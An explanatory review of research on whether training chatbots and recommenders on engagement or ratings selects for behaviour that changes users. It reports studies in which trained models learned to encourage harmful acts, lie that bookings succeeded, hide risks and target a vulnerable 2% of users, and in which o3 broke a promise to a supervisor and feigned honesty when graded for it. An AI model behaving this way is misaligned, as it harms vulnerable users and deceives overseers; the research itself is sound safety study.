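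An older study, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), did train a chatbot on conversation length. It was one of several small chatbots, each trained on a single reward. People rated it 13.6 out of a possible 35, against 15.4 for one trained to elicit positive sentiment. The comparison reports ratings, votes and a combined measure of user reactions, so it doesn't show whether length training made conversations longer. Another chatbot in the study was trained on a combination of rewards, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. It exploited the rewards by asking a question every turn, though one of them was for asking questions.

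The closest test on deployment logs is *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. The researchers tried to predict how many more messages a user would send, but abandoned that signal because their best classifier was right only 58.7% of the time. Selecting instead for replies that users were likely to answer raised the share that sought information from 32.5% to 47.5%. Most of that rise may have come from ranking itself, since choosing the model's most probable reply gave 43.0%. The rise in controversial replies, from 17.0% to 24.5%, is stronger evidence of the signal's effect, because their share fell slightly when replies were ranked by probability.

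That study covered one round and never retrained the chatbot. The researchers suggested that redeploying the chatbot might correct an excess of questions, because users would react to the extra questions. Retraining could therefore weaken the habit rather than amplify it, and only a test over several rounds can show which happens.

Such a test could start with a model that adds hooks to 10% of its replies. For each of several thousand prompts, the model would write several replies, and a simulated user would continue the conversation from each one. The experimenters would add hooks at random to measure how much they lengthen conversations, which gives the ratio needed to predict growth in later rounds. They would then retrain copies of the model under different rules for ten rounds.

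| Training rule | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Imitate every reply once | Whether a real model stays neutral |
| Weight replies by the turns that followed | Whether length weighting causes drift |
| Shuffle those weights among replies to the same prompt | Whether uneven weights alone cause drift |
| Weight by length, with one-tenth or half anchor data | Whether the predicted threshold exists |

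The shuffled version is the essential control because it uses the same replies and the same set of weights for each prompt but breaks the link between a reply and the length of its conversation. If hooks spread under length weighting but not under shuffled weights, that link must be responsible. The experimenters should keep the simulated users fixed at first, so that changes in who stays don't affect the result, and test retention separately later. They should also measure hooks on a fixed set of opening prompts. With 2,000 replies, the margin of error around 10% would be about 1.3 percentage points, small enough to detect the predicted rise to 14.3% after one round.

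The hard part is finding simulated users who leave when real people would. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) note in *Flipping the Dialogue* that assistants instructed to play users rarely end conversations. They trained a model on the user's side of 343,951 real conversations, including a marker for the point where the user stopped. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* describes a newer version that reveals what the user wants at a more realistic pace.

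Simulators can still get conversation length badly wrong. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real conversations averaged 4.31 turns, while simulated ones averaged between 3.55 and 8.62, depending on the simulator. A constant error matters less here, because every training rule would be tested with the same simulator. It would be a bigger problem if simulated users reacted to hooks differently from people.

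*PRISM-X* (2026) compared human and simulated users and found a difference of this kind. In conversations with humans, relationship-seeking by either the user or the model predicted more of it from the other at the next turn. With simulated users, neither effect appeared, and the model sought less of a relationship when the user sought more. A simulation that found no drift could therefore have missed a feedback loop that exists with people.

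A human trial could be much smaller than the simulation, because it needs only the models from the last round. Experimenters could randomly assign people to the length-weighted model or the shuffled one, then compare how long they talk and whether they come back. They should also ask participants whether and when they got what they came for, to see how much of the conversation came afterward.

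## When training rewards changing the user

If hooks spread under length weighting in the proposed experiment, that would show that training had selected for them. It would take separate evidence to show that the hooks had changed anyone, and different evidence again to show that the model was trying to keep people talking.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Training selected the behavior | The behavior spreads under the training rule, but not under a control that breaks the link between the behavior and the reward |
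| Training rewards influencing users | The reward rises because users changed or different users stayed, and the advantage disappears when the model can't benefit from that change |
| The model pursues engagement as a goal | The model's replies change when its beliefs about what prolongs conversations change, even if users and developers want something else |

Suppose a chatbot often ends its replies with cliffhangers. Training may have selected them simply because people were already curious. If months of cliffhangers have made people impatient with plain answers, the chatbot also scores better because it changed their tastes. If the chatbot has engagement as a goal, it should switch to another tactic when it learns that cliffhangers drive people away, whereas a chatbot with only a habit would keep using them until further training changed it.

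Selection can work on agents that have no goals at all. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a line of identical agents in which users' rewards determine which copies survive. The copies inherit only a rule for how often to take each action in each situation. Suppose users reward finishing the task in 70% of generations and some other action in the rest, all copies face the same conditions at once, and only rewarded copies reproduce. A line that always finishes the task dies out the first time users reward the other action. If a share f of the copies finish the task, long-run growth depends on

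0.7 × log f + 0.3 × log(1 − f)

which is highest at f = 0.7. The fastest-growing line therefore matches how often users reward each action, although no copy knows anything about rewards. (A chatbot has many users with different wishes at the same moment, so it doesn't face this all-or-nothing risk, and selection can favor the better-rewarded reply every time.)

Reward hacking doesn't require a goal either. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a well-known AI agent that spun a boat in circles, which earned it reward. The agent had no concept of reward, so it wasn't seeking it. A model can also seek reward and behave well, for instance by declining to cheat on a coding test because it expects a grader to notice.

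### Learners that change their own inputs

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how training can come to reward influence over users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behavior. For example, a news site that runs inflammatory stories may drive away moderate readers, and it may also make the remaining readers more interested in such stories. Either change could improve the score of a system judged on its predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

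Such shifts aren't always bad. A good collision alarm makes its own predictions wrong because it prompts drivers to brake. Whether a shift is bad depends on whether the designers wanted the learner to improve its score that way.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would raise the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner would pick up the behavior given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner engages in the behavior. All three terms describe scores and behavior, so a learner can pursue an incentive in this sense without wanting anything.

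They built two very simple tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers each round, both averaging zero, and is scored on its squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the current round's expected error. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes all the error on the first number in the next round. This lowers the total error over time if the first number's variance is above 0.25. Ordinary training, which reduces only the current error, should never learn this strategy.

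The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to count only its current reward, so it was supposed to defect. Cooperation is the unwanted result here because it means the agent is giving up reward now to improve its future conditions.

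#### How an outer loop exposes the incentive

Learners given ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The scoring method did not change, and each learner still optimized only its immediate reward. But a learner that had happened to cooperate in earlier rounds now had better conditions and a higher score, so the outer loop copied it. Large populations trained this way often failed the tests. Shorter intervals also made failure more common, because the outer loop replaced learners more often.

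An outer loop isn't always necessary. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, on its own. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although it counted only its current reward. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, which raised its current reward, but the method credits the current move. Chat logs could mislead training in the same way. If a chatbot has already led its users to like cliffhangers, cliffhangers will get good ratings in its logs, and a training rule based only on the next message will still favor them.

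A company that compares model versions in A/B tests and builds on the winner is running a loose form of outer loop. Meta judged its character models on a week of engagement. A version that made someone more attached to a character on Monday would get credit for the messages that person sent on Friday, even if its training had rewarded only single replies. Nobody has shown that this happened at Meta, and better replies alone could explain its gains.

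#### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates moves on before it can benefit, and the next one to arrive gets the higher score, so the outer loop has little tendency to copy cooperators. Swapping reduced the unwanted behavior in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, though up to 20% of moves were still cooperative with ten learners and an outer-loop step after every round.

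It did not work well in their more realistic test, a simulated news recommender. In that simulation, showing someone an article always increased their interest in its topic. People became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 matched trials with and without the outer loop, and scored the recommenders on how accurately they predicted clicks.

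The outer loop made recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Part of this could come from better recommenders having more effect on people, but above 60% accuracy, recommenders from the outer loop also changed users more than equally accurate ones from ordinary training. Below 60%, they changed users less.

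Krueger and colleagues' simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so it can't show that real recommendations do. Research on deployed recommenders would have to test that. The simulation does show that changing the training procedure can increase the influence on users while the stated objective stays the same. It matters for chat products that context swapping failed, because the obvious counterpart, moving users between model versions during an A/B test, might also fail. Moving users would also make it harder to measure how any one version affects people over time.

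### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a loop much closer to chatbot retraining. In each round, simulated users talked to the latest model and gave some replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training then made replies like the upvoted ones more likely and replies like the downvoted ones less likely. The researchers repeated this until ratings stopped improving. They started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users and rated the replies, except in action advice (one of the four settings below), where OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings.

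| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Badly wants to do something harmful, such as use drugs, and rewards support | To encourage it |
| Booking help | Wants a booking that a software error prevents, can't see the error and dislikes hearing about it | To say the booking succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Action advice | Is unsure about doing something harmful, enjoys it if they go ahead and then gives higher ratings | To leave out the risks |
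| Political questions | Reveals a political view in the question | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The original model rarely behaved harmfully, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme, even though nobody had written a reward for deception or encouragement. Random variation in the model's replies, the training method's only source of new behavior, was enough to produce it.

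All four settings show selection, since the behavior spread as training increased the ratings. Therapy talk and political questions lasted a single exchange, so the model mainly learned to satisfy a wish the user already had. In booking help, the good rating depended on a false belief the model had created. Action advice was the only setting where the reward depended on changing what the user did next. It is therefore the best example of training that rewards influence, but Williams and colleagues call the setup unrealistic because they assumed that the harmful act would turn out to be pleasant.

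None of the rewards measured engagement. The behavior closest to engagement-seeking was another trick in booking help, where the model sometimes ignored the error and asked for more information. This added a turn without bringing the user closer to a ticket.

#### Harm aimed at 2% of users

Most people probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-talk experiment with two kinds of user. Only the "gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model received a short description of each user's character, which presented gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

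Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the model could tell the groups apart only by details other than a statement that someone was gullible.

A minority of 2% would have little effect on a model that had to treat everyone alike. In Hashimoto and colleagues' example, where one prediction had to serve two groups, the prediction ended up fitting the larger group. But a model that can tell users apart can fit each group separately, much as an ideal imitator fits each context separately. The good ratings that 98% of users give to sensible advice then do little to protect the other 2%.

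Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Even when every user was gameable, training often barely changed scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark. When 2% of users in therapy talk were gameable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. The harmful behavior depended on cues that the benchmarks' ordinary prompts probably didn't contain.

### Safety data and judge models

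Williams and colleagues first tried adding safety data. They mixed two public collections of good and bad replies into every round, making up as much as 75% of the training data. Harmful behavior in therapy conversations fell only a little, but benchmark scores improved, so a company using this method might have believed it had solved the problem.

This differs from the earlier length-weighting example, where anchor data making up half the total kept hooks at about 16%. That calculation assumed that the anchor data contained replies to the same prompts, whereas general safety data may contain few replies to someone who is dependent on the chatbot and wants approval to start drinking again. If so, even a large amount of it would have little influence on how the model replies in that situation.

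They also had GPT-4o-mini judge conversations and keep harmful ones from serving as good examples. They tried four versions:

- a general question about whether the chatbot had behaved harmfully;
- the same question with a written set of principles;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with anything above 2 rejected;
- the general question again, but with rejected conversations used as bad examples rather than discarded.

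Judging often reduced harmful behavior, but no version of it was clearly best. In booking help, it led the model to stop falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steer people away from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than a false confirmation, which the user will eventually discover.

The selection rule for filters shows how this can happen. In this invented example, a model that can't complete a booking admits the error 85% of the time, lies 10% of the time and tries to talk the user out of the trip 5% of the time. Users approve of 10% of the admissions, 90% of the lies and half the attempts to dissuade them. The next model imitates the approved replies exactly, and the judge catches every lie but nothing else.

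| Rounds | Dissuasion without a judge | Dissuasion with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 23% |
| 2 | 12% | 60% |
| 3 | 8% | 88% |

Without the judge, lies soon replace dissuasion because users prefer them. With the judge removing lies, dissuasion competes only with honest admissions, which users dislike. A filter that catches one kind of bad reply can therefore make another kind common if the rating still rewards it.

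In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed much of the harmful behavior from the training data, but the model still learned to behave harmfully, apparently by generalizing from borderline replies that had passed. In booking help and action advice, the judge missed many of the subtler cases. Stricter judging might help there, but the therapy and political results suggest that a filter can fail even when it catches most of the behavior it targets.

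### Simulated users and short conversations

The obvious objection to these experiments is that Williams and colleagues chose what the simulated users would reward. It isn't very surprising that a model learns to encourage drug use if users reward it for doing so. They reply that only a small minority of users needs to behave this way, and the 2% result supports them. They also cite a user study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing external evaluators that wrong answers were right. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit than evaluators, because a model usually knows more about a user.

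This reply shows that a vulnerable minority could be enough, but not how large that minority is, how often its members press thumbs up, or how clearly they stand out in real conversations. The simulation also gave the model a description of each user, which a real chatbot would have to infer from the conversation or its memory of earlier ones. Williams and colleagues did not try their loop on real people because of cost and ethical problems, so evidence about real users has to come from deployed assistants, such as the version of GPT-4o that became sycophantic in 2025.

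The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Harmful behavior evidently developed without a long relationship, but such short exchanges can't show whether a model would learn to make someone gradually more dependent on it. In exploratory runs, Williams and colleagues trained over up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training rather than to any safety in longer conversations.

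Similar behavior emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model. All of these models are from 2024. A stronger model might be better at noticing who is vulnerable, but its safety training might also be harder to undo. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

### Whether a model pursues its reward

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it was willing to manipulate people for their own supposed benefit. Training had not used any scratchpad reasoning, yet the reasoning had shifted to support whatever training rewarded. Because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its reply, this is uncertain evidence that the model has a goal.

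The reply alone isn't enough to identify the model's motivation either. A cliffhanger could come from copying magazine prose, trying to please the user or trying to prolong the chat, and it would earn the same reward in each case. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes a framework in which rewarding a behavior also strengthens whichever motivation led to it, at the expense of the model's other motivations. Two models could therefore go through the same training and use cliffhangers equally often, but differ in what they would do next.

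Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test motives by changing what a model believes. Their subject is reward-seeking, the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model, such as a reward model or an automatic check. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on made-up documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders prefer one way of writing a piece of code while users or developers prefer another. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The difference in behavior is the measure:

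grader gap = rate of a feature when the grader favors it − rate when the other party favors it

A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains why teaching a model a single belief wouldn't be enough. A model that reads about graders who like a certain coding style might adopt that style because it assumes users like it too, or just because the documents brought the style to mind. Teaching the model that the grader and another party have conflicting preferences helps rule out both explanations.

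They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
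|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before reading any documents. Most of its gap therefore comes from becoming honest when it believed honesty would score well. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might think the model was trustworthy.

The gap in favor of the grader also tended to grow over the run when averaged across 14 tests of harmless coding-style choices, while gaps between other parties changed much less. The measure also worked on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. The gap was 86 points in a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 points in the unmodified model.

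In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, using public versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models seek reward, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

The o3 experiments also don't show that any model pursues engagement. They concern coding and honesty tasks, and Højmark and colleagues note that the same model might reason about graders in those tasks but rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat. To test for an engagement goal, researchers could teach one copy of a chatbot that users prefer long answers but short ones prolong conversations, and teach another copy the reverse. If each copy chose the style it believed would prolong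 conversations over the style it believed users preferred, that would be good evidence of the goal.

Even then, researchers would need to rule out other motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favor about equally, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. A chatbot might prolong conversations because it seeks high scores and has learned that long conversations score well. It would stop once it believed the scoring had changed, whereas one that sought engagement for its own sake would continue.

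### Training across many kinds of users

A company's users want very different things, and this variety may affect which strategies training selects. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, even very rare reward-seeking can become dominant if training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements could help test arguments like the one about diversity.

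A toy calculation shows why variety among users might matter. Suppose each successful use in training multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.01, and a company has enough computing power for 1,000 updates. One strategy is a habit that works on a single kind of user, such as cliffhangers for curious people. The other is a general strategy of working out what each user will reward and then doing it. If all users are alike, both strategies get 1,000 updates, and whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If there are 20 kinds of user, each habit gets only 50 updates and grows by a factor of 1.6, while the general strategy still gets 1,000 and grows by a factor of about 21,000. The general strategy could start thousands of times rarer than any habit and still overtake them all.

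The calculation assumes that the general strategy gets as much reward as the best habit for each kind of user, and that practice with one kind carries over fully to the others. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Still, the calculation suggests that adding more kinds of users won't necessarily make a model safer. It would weaken a crude habit that only some people like, but it might strengthen the model's ability to adapt to each person. In Williams and colleagues' therapy-talk environment, that ability let the model give most users good advice and encourage a few to harm themselves.

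The reward, not variety, determines what the general strategy aims at. The most widely useful strategy may be to find out what keeps each person talking if the company rewards long conversations, or what each person needs if it rewards solved problems, which a good assistant should find out anyway. If the reward is a thumbs up, the two strategies can look identical until someone wants to hear something that isn't good for them.

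## What recommender systems show about feedback loops

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products a person sees. Companies have been retraining them on users' behavior for much longer than they have been retraining chatbots, so recommenders are a good source of evidence on the third premise, that a small effect compounds over rounds of retraining. The effect often compounds in simulations, but field studies mostly find small effects, and some find none.

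### Learning from clicks on items the system chose

A recommender predicts how likely a user is to engage with each item, shows the items with the highest scores and records what the user does. It is then retrained on those records. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

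Clicks are an imperfect record of what people want, because people can click only on what they see, and they favor items near the top of a list. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) models the preference for top items by multiplying an item's appeal by its rank to the power −0.8. An item in tenth place then needs more than six times the appeal of the top item to be clicked instead. If a recommender wrongly ranks a good item tenth, that item will look unpopular in the next dataset.

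If a recommender scores an item too low to show it to anyone, the item gets no clicks that could correct the score. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar gap in lending, where a bank may have repayment data only for the applicants it approved. Chat logs have the same gap because they contain users' reactions only to the replies the model wrote, not to others it could have written.

### Simulated users whose interests change

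Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens if seeing an item also changes a user's interest in it. They represent interest as a number μ, and the chance of a click as 1/(1 + e^−μ). A user with μ = 0 clicks half the time. In their simulations, each showing changes interest by a fixed step δ:

- after a click, new interest = old interest + δ
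- without a click, new interest = old interest − δ

The average change is therefore δ × (2 × click probability − 1). If δ is positive, a user's slight initial interest or boredom tends to grow. With δ = 0.01, a user who clicks 73% of the time would need about 280 showings, on average, to reach 95%.

Jiang and colleagues say that interest "degenerates" when it moves arbitrarily far from where it started. They proved that it moves away permanently if each step has a maximum size and, at both extremes, the average change pushes interest further out by at least some fixed amount. They also proved a weaker result under milder conditions, in which interest eventually passes any limit but may come back. The weaker result is less alarming than it sounds, because even an interest that tends to return to its usual level can satisfy it. Over unlimited time, a rare run of chance will carry such an interest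 past any limit.

In a simpler version of their model, without randomness, each round multiplies the user's interest by one constant and adds another. Interest settles at a fixed value if the multiplier is between −1 and 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Hardt's formula for retraining has the same threshold, but it describes changes in the model rather than the user.

#### How exploration slows the loop

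Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user and 100 items. They showed five items at each of 5,000 steps and averaged the results over 30 runs. They compared five recommenders, listed here from fastest to slowest degeneration.

| Recommender | How it chooses items |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Knows δ for every item and shows those with the highest |
| Oracle | Knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the top five |
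| Thompson sampling | Learns from clicks and picks at random among plausible favorites |
| Upper confidence bound | Learns from clicks but gives a bonus to items it has rarely shown |
| Random | Ignores the user |

Every recommender except the random one quickly narrowed its recommendations to about five items. The two that had the most information about the user narrowed fastest, so more accurate prediction made the narrowing worse.

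Exploration, which means showing items other than the current favorites, usually slowed the process. But adding a little random noise to the oracle's scores sped it up, because the noise helped the oracle find items in which interest could grow faster, and only larger amounts slowed it down.

Adding new items slowed degeneration more reliably. With upper confidence bound, interest almost stopped degenerating when the pool grew from 100 items to 600 over 10,000 steps. With Thompson sampling, the pool had to grow to about 50,000 for the same effect. Neither growth rate was enough for the two oracles, which kept recommending the same items.

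These results depend heavily on the sign of δ. Jiang and colleagues drew it at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so it was negative for about half of the items. Clicking one of those items lowers interest in it, as when someone tires of a joke. Under the paper's own rule, interest in these items tends to return to the middle, although the paper treats every item as degenerating permanently. A chatbot's hooks could likewise create a growing loop if answering one cliffhanger makes people more likely to answer the next, but the effect would fade if people got tired of cliffhangers.

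### Retraining when tastes stay fixed

A loop can also change behavior even when users' tastes don't change. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, 100 users with fixed tastes each consumed one item per round, and ten new items arrived every round. Users could judge about 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it. The recommenders ranked items using signals such as overall popularity, friends' choices, or patterns in everyone's past choices.

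Chaney and colleagues compared two training schedules, running each in ten simulated worlds. In one, the recommender trained once, after 50 rounds of random recommendations, and then ran for another 50. In the other, it started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

To measure how alike users became, they paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar and calculated

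similarity = items both users consumed / items either user consumed

If two people have each watched 50 videos and 20 of those are the same, they have watched 80 different videos between them, so their similarity is 20/80, or 25%. Some overlap is desirable, since people with similar tastes should like similar things. Chaney and colleagues therefore subtracted the similarity the same users would have had under an ideal recommender that knew their true tastes.

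After a single round of training, the excess similarity was small and soon disappeared. With repeated retraining, it kept growing for every method except random recommendation, and users did not get correspondingly more value from their choices. This comparison is the clearest support in the recommender literature for the third premise, because the two schedules differed mainly in how often the system learned from behavior it had influenced.

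Users who got less value than they would have from the ideal recommender also tended to have more excess similarity. This correlation could arise because people with unusual tastes are hard to serve. In a preliminary test, weighting the training data to correct for the recommender's influence reduced the excess similarity and increased the value users got.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated periodic retraining using data from Amazon in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. Individual shoppers bought a wider variety of products, while purchases overall became concentrated on a few popular ones. Shoppers became more alike over time under some recommenders but not all. The study doesn't establish how general these results are. It also doesn't show whether the feedback loop would make people use a system more, because every simulated user consumed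 exactly one item per round.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of recommender. A myopic recommender selects items to match the user's current tastes. A long-horizon recommender uses reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a series of recommendations, so it can increase engagement by changing what the user will like later.

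In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a user's taste is a direction on a circle, and engagement is highest when an item points the same way. Users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users' choices are less random in some parts of the circle, which makes users there easier to satisfy. A recommender could therefore increase engagement by shifting users' tastes toward those parts.

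Both kinds of recommender changed users' tastes, the long-horizon one much more strongly. Carroll and colleagues measured the change by scoring how well the chosen items would have suited the same user if their tastes had never changed, and if they had seen only random recommendations. The second case is their stand-in for how tastes would develop naturally. They then trained new recommenders to maximize the sum of these two scores and the score for the actual user, which penalizes moving users away from either version of themselves.

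| Recommender | Fit with current tastes | Fit with original tastes | Fit with "natural" tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement from users who, by their original standards, would not have wanted what it showed them. The penalty removed most of this effect but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, but a company that sells advertising might consider it large.

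A real company can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated interaction histories. The model overestimated the sum for a long-horizon recommender trained without the penalty, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. But its estimates still ranked that recommender well below the penalized one, and a company would need that comparison before a release.

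Carroll and colleagues deliberately created conditions in which changing users would increase the recommender's reward, so their results show how training could exploit such conditions but not how common they are. For chatbots, the difference between the myopic and long-horizon recommenders matters most. Rating a single reply is closer to the myopic target, while weighting conversations by length is closer to the long-horizon one because it credits a reply with everything the user does afterward.

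### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

Simulations have to assume how people respond, but Milli and colleagues measured what Twitter's engagement ranking showed to 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking selected for each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated the tweets in random order without being told which list each came from.

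The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely tweets varied in the chronological list.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Tweet expresses anger | +0.47 SD |
| Tweet expresses hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 SD |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 SD |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 SD |
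| Reader wants to see tweets like it (political tweets only) | −0.18 SD |

Twitter had found in its own randomized tests that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. Yet users wanted the tweets it selected only slightly more than those in a chronological list, and they wanted its political tweets less. A company that tracked only average satisfaction would have seen a small improvement and missed the decline for political tweets.

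The study compared the two lists at one point in time, so it doesn't test compounding. Milli and colleagues point out that the comparison might understate the ranking's long-term effect, since a ranking influences whom people follow and therefore what appears in their chronological list. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

### Effects that outlast the algorithm

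Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) later tested that possibility in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X (formerly Twitter) to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

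| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | no detectable effect | no detectable effect |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 SD | −0.01 SD (not significant) |

An effect of 0.12 SD would move someone from the median opinion to about the 55th percentile. That is a small change for one person, but it could matter across an electorate.

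Turning the algorithm on and turning it off had different effects, apparently because the accounts users choose to follow preserve its influence. People who switched to the algorithmic feed followed more conservative activists. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in those of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so much of the content they cared about stayed the same. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed might also differ from other users in unmeasured ways.

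This helps explain an earlier null result from a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one reduced engagement but had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Turning an algorithm off may be a poor way to measure the effects it has already had. Still, the experiment on X shows only that the effect lasted, not that it compounded.

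### Small and opposite effects on YouTube

Studies disagree about the common worry that YouTube leads viewers to ever more extreme videos. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) includes studies that found "filter bubbles", in which people mostly see content they already agree with, and others that found YouTube's recommendations breaking these bubbles down.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the recommender's influence from viewers' own choices. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of whom watched some far-right content. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then continued with the videos the person had watched next, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations.

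On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist content and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. The recommendations therefore moved the heaviest viewers of far-right content back toward the center, whereas a loop that reinforced existing tastes would have made their viewing more partisan.

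In another experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos, however long the earlier history was. On the homepage they became rarer, but a few remained after 90 videos. The homepage also changed more slowly for bots with a longer far-right history.

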